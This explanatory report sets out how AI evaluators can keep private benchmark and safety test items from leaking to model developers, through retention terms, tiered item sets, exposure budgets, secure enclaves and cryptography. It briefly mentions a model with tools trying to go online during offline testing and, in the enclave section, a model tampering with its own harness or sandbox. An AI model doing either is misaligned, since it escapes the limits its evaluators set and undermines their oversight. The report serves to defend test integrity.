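The storage settings are the easiest to check. On an OpenAI account, the evaluator can send a harmless prompt through the Responses API with saving switched on, then try to retrieve the response. If ZDR is working, the API should have nothing to return. This check doesn't cover OpenAI's misuse logs, but it would catch the common mistake of running a test from the wrong account. OpenAI's customers can change the ZDR setting for individual projects, so the evaluator should run the check in the project it will use for the real test.

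Anthropic's customers set retention separately for each workspace, a division of an account with its own settings. A workspace that can reach a model under the 30-day rule cannot normally have ZDR. If an engineer turns on retention to try Fable 5.2 in the workspace the evaluator uses for Opus 5, the Opus 5 tests could lose their protection too. The evaluator should use a separate workspace for each model. It can also check the Opus 5 workspace by sending Fable 5.2 a harmless prompt from there. If Fable 5.2 answers and Anthropic has not authorised an exception, retention is probably on.

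Logs offer a partial check on human review. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs that show when somebody has accessed their data. If the evaluator holds the data in its own cloud account, the cloud company can record each time the developer's software reads a file. A read two weeks after the test, for example, would need an explanation. But a log of reads can't show what the software did with the text afterwards, and if the developer supplies the log, the evaluator has to trust the developer that it is accurate.

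The contract should make the developer responsible for its subcontractors, which are easy to overlook. For example, when an evaluator sends prompts to OpenAI's US or European regional addresses, the internet company Cloudflare decrypts the traffic for OpenAI in that region before any model processes it. The evaluator has no contract with such companies, so it has no direct claim against them, and it can't easily tell whether they have kept anything.

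Deletion is almost impossible to verify from outside. The developer can sign a statement that it has deleted the items, but the evaluator can't search the developer's backups. If the evaluator controls the only encryption keys, it can destroy them at the end of the run, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable. Any unencrypted copies that the developer's software made while the keys worked would remain readable.

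An audit can go further than any of these checks because the auditor can inspect the developer's systems directly. The auditor could check the retention settings that applied during the run, search the logs for the evaluator's account number, and ask to see how the developer handled a few flagged requests. The auditor could do most of this without seeing the test items. A small evaluator probably can't pay for a full audit or persuade a large developer to accept one. It may do better to ask for the relevant part of an audit the developer already commissions, along with written answers to specific questions about the run.

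A developer that refuses ZDR might accept narrower terms, such as: "The developer will store the evaluator's prompts for no more than 30 days. Only the two reviewers named below may read them, and the developer will report each access to the evaluator within two working days." The evaluator couldn't confirm every part, but it would know who could have seen the items and when they should be deleted. It could then decide whether to use its best items under these terms or only items it is willing to have exposed.

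## Choosing which items to send and how often

Even with good contract terms, an evaluator can't take an item back once a developer's computers have received it, which is a reason to send as few items as possible. But an evaluator that never shows its items to anyone may never learn that part of its test is wrong.

### Why let developers see some items

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its 350 problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in its newsletter. A month earlier, it had warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before it published new scores.

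A model that solves a faulty problem may get no credit because the answer on file is wrong. If every error had been of this kind, a perfect model would have scored 58%. When Epoch retested models on the corrected problems, all the scores rose but the ranking stayed much the same. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but the original scores understated how good AI had become at mathematics.

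If Epoch had published the FrontierMath problems, mathematicians would probably have found many of the errors sooner. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had most of the solutions for over a year, but Epoch's own review led to the corrections. An AI-assisted review can expose the items if the reviewing model runs behind an API.

Visible items can also help a developer find faults in the way an evaluator runs its test. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small games, scores a model on how few moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, leaving the model with a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000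 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI turned on two settings in its own API. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

Both of those scores come from the 25 games that ARC Prize has published, while the 7.8% comes from unpublished games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, but these are results from different tests, because ARC Prize's official scores never use the public games.

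OpenAI found the problem without seeing a private item. Its staff say an analysis released by ARC Prize prompted them to look more closely. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes that analysis, which covered 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that developers may use general settings open to every API customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's best score on unpublished games as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. So the fault that OpenAI found on public games also affected scores on hidden ones. However, public games can't reveal a mistake in a hidden answer key, and most of FrontierMath's errors were in problems the public could not see.

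Developers have a different reason for wanting to see safety items. If a safety team learns only that its model answered 12% of the dangerous prompts, it doesn't know what to fix. Google has dealt with this problem internally. According to *Gemini*, its report on the first Gemini models, a group outside the development team ran the tests used for governance, kept the datasets strictly held out, and passed on only high-level insights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a 2026 model card, describes a similar arrangement for specialists who try to provoke harmful answers by hand.

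An outside evaluator can do the same. It might tell the developer that the model helps with dangerous laboratory faults when the user claims to be a student, and write three new prompts to show this. The developer can then work on the weakness, and the evaluator can test the fix with items the developer has never received.

### Why hide the rest

If an evaluator gives the developer the failed items, it can no longer use them to tell whether a fix works generally or only on those items. Public items can also weaken the private test, because a developer can use them to prepare for similar private ones.

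In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they think this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are coloured grids with a hidden rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the newer benchmark, explains how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same type and solve them, has a program check the solutions, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such tasks, a private task is likely to resemble one the model has practised.

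ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC Prize uses for those numbers. The format was evidently in its training data, which is unsurprising for a public benchmark. This doesn't show that any private task leaked, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much the familiarity helped or whether Google intended it. Sometimes a developer prepares for a benchmark openly. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which are meant for learning the format.

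ARC Prize responded by making the public games of ARC-AGI-3 less like the private ones, which have a wider range of mechanics. The drawback is that outsiders now know less about what the private test contains, and a developer that does badly on it has less to investigate.

### Dividing the items into tiers

The usual compromise is to divide the items into tiers and decide who may see each tier. ARC-AGI-3 has three of the four tiers below.

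| Tier | Who receives the items | What they are for | Number in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice, and finding faults in the harness | 25 games |
| Semi-private | Developers' APIs | Official scores for closed models | 55 games |
| Private | A few trusted partners | Ranking entries in ARC Prize's competition | 55 games |
| Reserve | Nobody, and no model has processed them | Future tests | None listed |

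ARC Prize calls the tasks it sends through APIs "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak. Its official leaderboard never includes scores from public tasks. It released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such scores can mean.

If the other tiers leak, an evaluator can still test with items held in reserve. The safety benchmark AILuminate keeps such a reserve. ARC Prize relies instead on releasing a new benchmark roughly once a year.

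It also limits how often it exposes the semi-private games. It chooses which models to test, partly to protect the tasks, and will not run repeated tests to help a developer improve a model. Its policy calls for a single run rather than an average of several, and caps the cost at $10,000. A commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has too much to lose by offering a model that is good only at benchmarks. The revenue rule is a reasonable way to screen out obscure companies seeking publicity, but having many customers did not stop Meta from entering a specially tuned model on Arena.

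ARC Prize makes exceptions to its cost cap. It published 12 results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, covering six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. Each run cost about $17,000 to $50,000, well above the cap. OpenAI's servers would therefore have received most or all of the 55 games a dozen times. ARC Prize learned a lot about how the settings affect the score, but keeping the games private now depends heavily on OpenAI having stored nothing.

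The evaluator also needs to know how difficult each tier is, because a change in the gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign of a leak. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April 2026 paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description better. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by assigning items to its hidden tiers at random and testing a few models on every tier before anyone outside has seen the items.

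### Which parts of a test to conceal

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, based mostly at Stanford, argue that evaluators should hide a test's content and publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining the results into one score. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

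Truong and colleagues follow the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues think AI tests need even stricter secrecy, because a student remembers only a little of an exam, while an API receives the whole text every time.

The paper offers case studies and economic theory, but no experiment comparing hidden tests with open ones. Besides the SAT, the cases are NIST's face recognition tests, Chatbot Arena, a private leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, and Stanford's HELM, which publishes almost everything. In one theoretical model, people who don't know how much each part of a test will count have to spread their effort over all the parts. In another, secrecy makes the results less accurate because the person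 who sets the rules doesn't know what the people under test believe the rules to be. Truong and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the theoretical models favour some secrecy, but an evaluator can't use the theory to work out how much a particular test needs.

They are also inconsistent about scoring, counting the rules for marking and combining answers as content to hide but elsewhere including scoring criteria among the things to publish. They would hide the formula because developers on Arena know exactly how votes become a ranking and can tune their models to win votes. For most tests, though, publishing the formula helps readers more than it helps developers exploit the test. ARC-AGI-3's public formula squares a model's efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many moves as a person gets a quarter of the credit for a level. Knowing this doesn't help a model work out the rules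 of a new game. An evaluator can publish a formula like this and keep the scoring guide for each item private.

Some researchers would rather publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new items. Anybody could then repeat the test, and no developer would have privileged access. This suits subjects in which new questions are cheap to write and harmless to publish. It wouldn't work for the virologist's items, which are expensive to write and could do harm if published.

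Truong and colleagues also warn that every API test exposes the hidden items again, so hiding them once is not enough. They recommend replacing the hidden items, generating new ones or limiting how often any model receives them.

### Working out an exposure budget

Suppose an evaluator has 1,200 reserve items and decides to use each one in a single test. Larger tests give more precise scores but use up the reserve sooner. For a model that gets a share *p* of such items right, the standard error of its score on *n* items is

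standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This is largest at a score of 50%, so the figures below are calculated at that score. The last column shows how far apart two scores from separate batches must be for luck to be an unlikely explanation, by the usual 95% standard.

| Items per test | Number of tests | Standard error | Gap needed between two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6.5 points | 18 points |
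| 120 | 10 | 4.6 points | 13 points |
| 300 | 4 | 2.9 points | 8 points |
| 600 | 2 | 2.0 points | 6 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many items. An evaluator that only wants to know whether a model is near 20% or near 80% can manage with 60 items. One that has to detect a ten-point improvement needs about 200 in each test, and its reserve will last six tests.

At the fees Epoch advertised for FrontierMath, a test of 120 items uses up $36,000 to $120,000 worth of problems. Few evaluators could afford that for every new model.

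The evaluator can send the same 120 items to every current model in one round of testing, because a model can't have trained on items that its developer first received after the training ended. The exposure will matter only for later models. With four rounds a year, 1,200 items would last two and a half years. Using the same items also makes the comparison between models more precise, because an unusually hard batch lowers all their scores together. Each round should take days rather than weeks, since developers can change how a model refuses requests in less than a month.

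An item that has gone only to OpenAI may still be good for testing Google's next model. The evaluator can keep a record of which companies have received each item, including any routers and cloud hosts, and retire items for one developer at a time. Scale AI applies a similar rule on its leaderboard, blocking models that may have seen its prompts through an API.

Repeating items within a round makes the score more precise only if the model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose half the variance in the score comes from differences between items and half from the model's inconsistency. Asking each of 120 items ten times instead of once then cuts the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.4. To get the same precision by asking each item once, the evaluator would need about 218 items.

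How much those repeats matter depends on which risk the evaluator is worried about. A developer that intends to misuse the items needs only one copy, so nine more make little difference. But if the worry is that logs will end up in training data by accident, ten copies are worse than one. With zero data retention, repeating items is usually the better choice. Under a 30-day storage rule, an evaluator with plenty of items might prefer to ask more questions once each.

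The evaluator should draw each batch at random from the reserve, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. If it uses its best items first, later scores won't be comparable with earlier ones. It should also test the account, the harness and the marking on public items first, so that a wrong setting or a series of timeouts doesn't waste a private batch.

### Replacing what has been used

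An evaluator can use each item in only one round, replace the whole hidden set after about a year, or have a program generate new variants for every test.

| Method | Cost | Comparing scores over time | Use for expert-written hazard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single use | High, because every round needs new items | Good while batches come from the same reserve | Safest, but a small set runs out quickly |
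| Yearly replacement | One large batch a year | Good within a version, poor between versions | Possible if enough experts are available, though items stay in use after exposure |
| Generated variants | Low once the generator works | Good if the variants are equally hard | Poor, because an expert has to check every variant |

ARC Prize's work on ARC-AGI-3 shows what replacing test items every year involves. It set up its own game studio, and *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of environments made by human designers. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it. It paid each person $115 for a session of about nine games, so ten attempts at a game cost roughly $130 before bonuses, or about $7,000 for 55 games. The designers' time probably cost far more. ARC Prize found that thinking of new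 games was often harder than programming them.

Models may master a replacement benchmark within a year, and it then needs replacing even if nothing has leaked. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page announces that 2026 is the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in the official contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on its private tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3, a game-based agentic benchmark* (2026) reported that work on a fourth version had begun and a fifth was planned, with no fixed dates.

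Scores on each new version also can't be compared directly with scores on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-3 because the tests differ. An evaluator can link the old and new scores by running some older models on the new items, as long as developers still offer those models. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines is more dependable, because nobody can withdraw it and running it doesn't expose the items.

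Generated variants are much cheaper. A program might change the numbers in a mathematics problem and calculate the new answer, so each test is different. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment showed that this works well against rote learning. It works less well against a developer that knows the type of question, because the developer can write its own generator and train on the output. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its grids.

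Variants also work poorly for the virologist's question about the failed cell culture. If a program changed the temperature or the cell type, a different step might cause the failure, or the culture might not fail at all. The new version might also be more dangerous to write down. A specialist would have to check each one, which removes most of the saving.

Using each hazard item only once is therefore the best choice while the supply lasts. *BioTIER* has 398 prompts that models are meant to refuse, which would cover three rounds of 120. After that, the evaluator could reuse those prompts to test open-weight models on its own machines and models from developers that never received them, and write new prompts only for developers that had already received the old ones.

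Used items are also useful because the evaluator no longer needs to keep them secret for future tests. It can publish the harmless ones so that outsiders can look for the kind of errors Epoch found. It can give a developer the safety items its model failed, since the next round will use different ones. It can send dangerous items to another evaluator or a government institute for checking, under the same confidentiality terms as before.

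## Running the test where the developer cannot read it

A private test item lasts longer if the developer never receives its text in readable form. Evaluators can ensure this for an open-weight model by running it on their own computers, but a closed model requires special hardware and the developer's cooperation. The first known test of this kind on a commercial developer's own model took place in 2026.

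### Testing offline

An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines should disconnect them from the internet first, because the software that runs the model may send usage statistics to the software's developers, and a model with tools may try to go online.

Other people then have to trust the evaluator to run the test correctly, as Rajore and colleagues point out. A developer that disputes its score can't repeat the test, because it has the weights but not the test items.

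Large models also need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. NVIDIA's H100, a common GPU (the type of processor that runs large models), holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 of them. An evaluator who rents the GPUs puts the test items on a cloud company's machines. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also develop models, so it is better not to rent from a company whose closed models will later be tested on the same items.

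Competitions can test other people's models offline too. In ARC Prize's contest, entrants submit a complete program, which runs on the host's machines without internet access, so it can't send the hidden puzzles anywhere. The entrant gets back a score. Models available only through an API can't be entered, so the contest can't rank the strongest closed models. It measures what entrants can do with open-weight models, or models of their own, on limited computing power.

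A developer could also lend its weights to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues write that evaluators with direct access to weights usually have a close relationship with the developer, for example as its employees. Lending is easier in medicine. MedPerf, a platform run by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, sends models to the institutions that hold patient data, so the data never leaves. But a stolen model that reads brain scans would do little harm compared with a stolen frontier model.

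If the developer won't share its model weights and the tester won't share its test items, both could give them to a third party, such as a government laboratory, which would run the test and report the score. The third party would need excellent security, because a single breach could expose both the weights and the items.

### Whom each arrangement requires people to trust

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built a platform called TRUCE that supports five ways of running a private test. The five differ mainly in whom the test's owner and the model's developer have to trust. The team tried the platform on public models and datasets, so the trial involved no real secrets.

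| Where the test runs | Who could read the items | Whom the evaluator has to trust | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API | The developer | The developer | Nobody with its weights |
| The evaluator's machines | The evaluator | Nobody else | The evaluator |
| A third party's machines | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| An enclave | The software inside it | The chip maker and whoever checked the software | The same people |
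| Both sides' machines, using cryptography | Nobody but the evaluator | The cryptography, and usually the developer to follow the protocol | The cryptography, and usually the evaluator to follow the protocol |

An enclave lets the two sides trust a chip maker instead of each other. The chip maker has no obvious interest in the test, but whether this is a good trade depends on how the enclave works.

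### How an enclave protects an item

If the evaluator runs the virologist's question on an ordinary machine in a cloud company's data centre, the company could read the question in memory. It could also run a different program from the one the evaluator asked for and send back false results.

The protection against this starts in the chip factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, an impostor could produce convincing signatures and the rest of the scheme would fail.

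When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. A cloud engineer who copied the memory or removed the disk should find only scrambled data.

The evaluator also needs to know which program is running inside. As the machine loads each layer of software, it computes a hash, a short string that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs the hashes, and this signed statement is called the attestation.

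A hash doesn't show what the software does, so whoever wrote it publishes the source code and lets outsiders rebuild the program from it. If the build is reproducible, everyone who rebuilds the program honestly gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator that lacks the skills to do this can rely on an auditor's rebuild. One honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a different hash.

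The evaluator releases the question only after its computer has verified the manufacturer's certificate and confirmed that the hashes match the expected ones. The computer also sends the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so that no one can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the enclave it has just checked can read what the evaluator sends.

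Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still allows remote logins, so an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the hashes. Enclave software must therefore run without remote logins, keyboards or screens, and its programs need strict limits on what they can send out.

That example also weakens a later suggestion in the same paper. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tampered with its own harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. But a hash computed when a program loads doesn't change if something later alters the program in memory, so the enclave would need a separate mechanism to detect that.

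Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layer, the chip's firmware, because its source code is closed. But the evaluator already has to trust the manufacturer for the signatures. The firmware is also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one evaluator.

### Keeping two secrets in one enclave

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company. A model test involves two secrets with different owners, and each owner wants to keep its secret from the other.

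Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave running the program. Both check the attestation, and then each sends in a balance. A model test could work the same way, with the weights and the items in place of the balances.

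The millionaires can read the whole program before they agree to it, but a developer may not want an evaluator to read all the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of them can send data anywhere. A program checks the hidden code against the list. The evaluator doesn't know exactly what the developer's code does, but it has good evidence that the code can't copy the virologist's question out of the enclave.

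### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried this across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a test of procedure. The trial used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's private tests.

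The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server with the real material and a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The enclave then received the real model and questions, ran the test, gave the result only to that researcher and shut down.

The test used five questions that were already public, and the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, checking and approving the computation. Some of them asked for a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection.

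The trial let the outside researcher see the model's whole architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model whose architecture is secret.

### The 2026 pilots

The next attempt used a real commercial model and real private items. In the pilots that Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026, two outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI.

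AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that supplied the prompts had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within the working groups that wrote the benchmark's rules. The Singapore institute brought its own private prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

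The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's main memory. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
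3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model or test to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its code and private material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

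AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the model's answers. Its own staff judged the answers, so it didn't need to send them to another company's model. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores and don't say how many prompts either evaluator used. The pilots are therefore evidence that two organisations can complete this procedure with real secrets, but readers can't use them to judge how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is.

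For an evaluator with a limited supply of items, the main attraction of an enclave is being able to reuse them. AVERI's prompts are no longer in the strict reserve, because a model has processed them, but if the enclave worked, no developer has received them. An evaluator could run the same 120 items in an enclave every quarter and compare the scores directly, while an API test under the single-use rule would need 480 items a year. Evaluators would be wise to keep some items out of the enclave in case somebody later finds a flaw in it.

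### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots fell short of the design in several ways. The most serious is that some proprietary code ran in the enclave that AVERI could not inspect or check against the list of permitted functions. To avoid this, Google would have had to rewrite the software that runs Gemini to use only open-source components, which the team judged too much engineering for the project. The team told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

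Software inside an enclave can still send data out, even though outsiders can't look in. The model's software communicated with the rest of the system through a channel that works only within one machine. That is a sensible restriction, but AVERI could not inspect all the code to confirm that the software had no other way to send data.

AVERI could not fully check the operating system either. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can build an identical file. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

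Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company, the supplier of the operating system and the verifier of the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google might have been able to get around the protection without help from Intel or NVIDIA, by changing software that AVERI could not independently check. There is no sign that it did, and many of its staff would probably have had to know about it.

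The 2024 trial separated these roles better, even though nothing in it needed protection. Microsoft supplied the cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation, and neither company was a party to the test. Google could copy that arrangement by running its model in a rival's cloud, but it would then rely on an enclave to protect its weights from a competitor. A developer that trusts the technology completely should be willing to do this, and it would be informative to see whether any developer would.

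Even with these gaps, the pilots protected AVERI much better than an API would have against accidental training on its prompts, because the prompts never passed through the systems that log ordinary requests. Accidental training is more likely than deliberate training.

Scaling to the largest models is a separate problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and it was already more than a year old when Isaac and colleagues announced the pilots, so "frontier-class" is a generous description. It fitted on one GPU. An enclave for the largest models, which run on many GPUs, would have to encrypt the traffic between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of that traffic might also reveal something about the model.

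Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code may slow this down more than the hardware does. Trask and colleagues say this human work is now the main bottleneck. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks won't repeat months of negotiation each time, so the two sides would need a standing agreement and a standard set of software that they review once and reuse.

### Is it really "double-blind"?

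"Dual confidentiality", a phrase from the paper's title, describes the 2026 pilots better than "double-blind". In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who treat them know who is receiving the real drug, which prevents their expectations from influencing the results. In the pilots, Google knew that AVERI was testing its model, and AVERI's staff knew which model they were testing when they read the answers. The arrangement kept two secrets, but it did nothing to stop a marker who disliked Google from judging its model harshly.

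Despite what the name might suggest, Google could still influence what AVERI tested, because it supplied the weights and AVERI could not inspect them. A developer could load a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells, much as Meta entered a customised model on Arena. Nothing suggests that Google did so, but ordinary software attestation would not reveal such a substitution.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by sending a few hundred harmless public prompts to both the model in the enclave and the same model through the public API, then comparing the answers. Large differences would need an explanation. The developer could also publish a hash of the weights before the test and have the enclave confirm that it loaded the same weights. This would stop the developer from switching models between tests, but it would tie the score to the product only if the public service also attested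 to the same hash.

### What attacks on enclaves mean for a test

Researchers have found many ways to extract data from enclaves. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention several types of attack on earlier hardware and argue that finding them helped the technology mature. That is partly right, because manufacturers can fix many flaws with new firmware, and an evaluator can refuse to send items to a machine with outdated firmware.

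Attacks that require physical access to the machine are harder to fix, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop them all. The cloud technicians who have access to an ordinary customer's machine have no interest in the customer's data, but when a developer hosts the test in its own data centre, the people with access work for the company the evaluator is trying to keep out.

This risk is tolerable for most tests. A developer can train on logged prompts by mistake, but an attack by staff on their own company's hardware would have to be deliberate. They would also need rare skills and would be taking a big risk for a few hundred questions. The virologist's most hazardous items deserve more caution, because other people might want them for reasons unrelated to test scores.

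So far, attackers have had more success with the software around and inside enclaves. Miller, who audits such systems, explains that the Phala server an attacker took over in autumn 2026 was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. At NEAR AI, another provider, the hardware worked as intended, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker exploited flaws in the ordinary software that served the model and ran malicious code inside the protected machine.

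Publishing the source code had not prevented this. Volunteer reviewers had warned about part of the weakness at NEAR AI as early as August, but missed the flaws that the attacker later used. Four volunteer reviews, including one of Miller's own, also missed a flaw in the encryption at Venice, a reseller of private AI services. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these companies' services.

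The security company Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that Meta built so that WhatsApp users could have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. If a company with Meta's resources built a system with this many flaws, an evaluator should be wary of any enclave software that no professional has audited. A small evaluator can't pay for such an audit alone, but several could share the cost, since they would probably all use the same software.

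### Using cryptography instead of special hardware

Cryptography can, in principle, remove the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, the developer's computer and the evaluator's computer work through the model's calculations together, exchanging messages that look random to both. At the end, the developer and evaluator learn the result without the developer learning the virologist's question or the evaluator learning the weights.

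Rajore and colleagues compared how long this takes with the time needed on an ordinary machine and in an enclave, using a system called EzPC for the cryptography. They averaged the times over ten samples for each model, and the language models processed 100 tokens per sample.

| Model | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, an early language model | 0.0014 seconds | 0.0016 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
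| Airavata, a Hindi language model | 0.0083 seconds | 0.0085 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Llama 2, with 7 billion weights | 0.053 seconds | 0.054 seconds | 12.3 seconds |

Compared with running Llama 2 on an ordinary machine, the enclave took about 1% longer and multi-party computation took about 230 times as long. At these speeds, the full test of 5,153 samples would take less than five minutes in an enclave and more than 17 hours with multi-party computation. The two computers in multi-party computation would also have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, while the enclave would need only about 26 gigabytes of weights and test items.

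Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of the cryptography "tractable", which is fair for a small model with short answers. In the Llama 2 test, the model predicts the last word of a passage. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a question about a failed cell culture, and it has to repeat its calculations for each one. It also likely has far more than 7 billion weights. Multi-party computation would be too slow to be practical for such a model.

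The method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The fastest versions assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly. Versions that don't assume this are slower.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, another cryptographic tool, to prove that a particular model produced a set of answers without revealing the model's weights. But the developer would normally run the model itself to make the proof, so it would still see the questions.

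### Encrypted inference services

Several AI companies now run models in enclaves for ordinary customers or are testing ways to do so. In these services, usually called private or confidential inference, the customer's software checks an attestation and then sends an encrypted prompt that only the software in the enclave can read. An evaluator could use such a service much like a normal API. The developer's weights would stay on its own machines, and the evaluator and developer wouldn't have to review each other's code before every test.

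OpenAI's version is the most relevant to evaluators because it would cover frontier models. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI introduced it at a developer conference on 29 September 2026, and Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. Prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing on isolated hardware whose security outsiders are supposed to be able to verify. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) that the product is still in alpha and has no public price.

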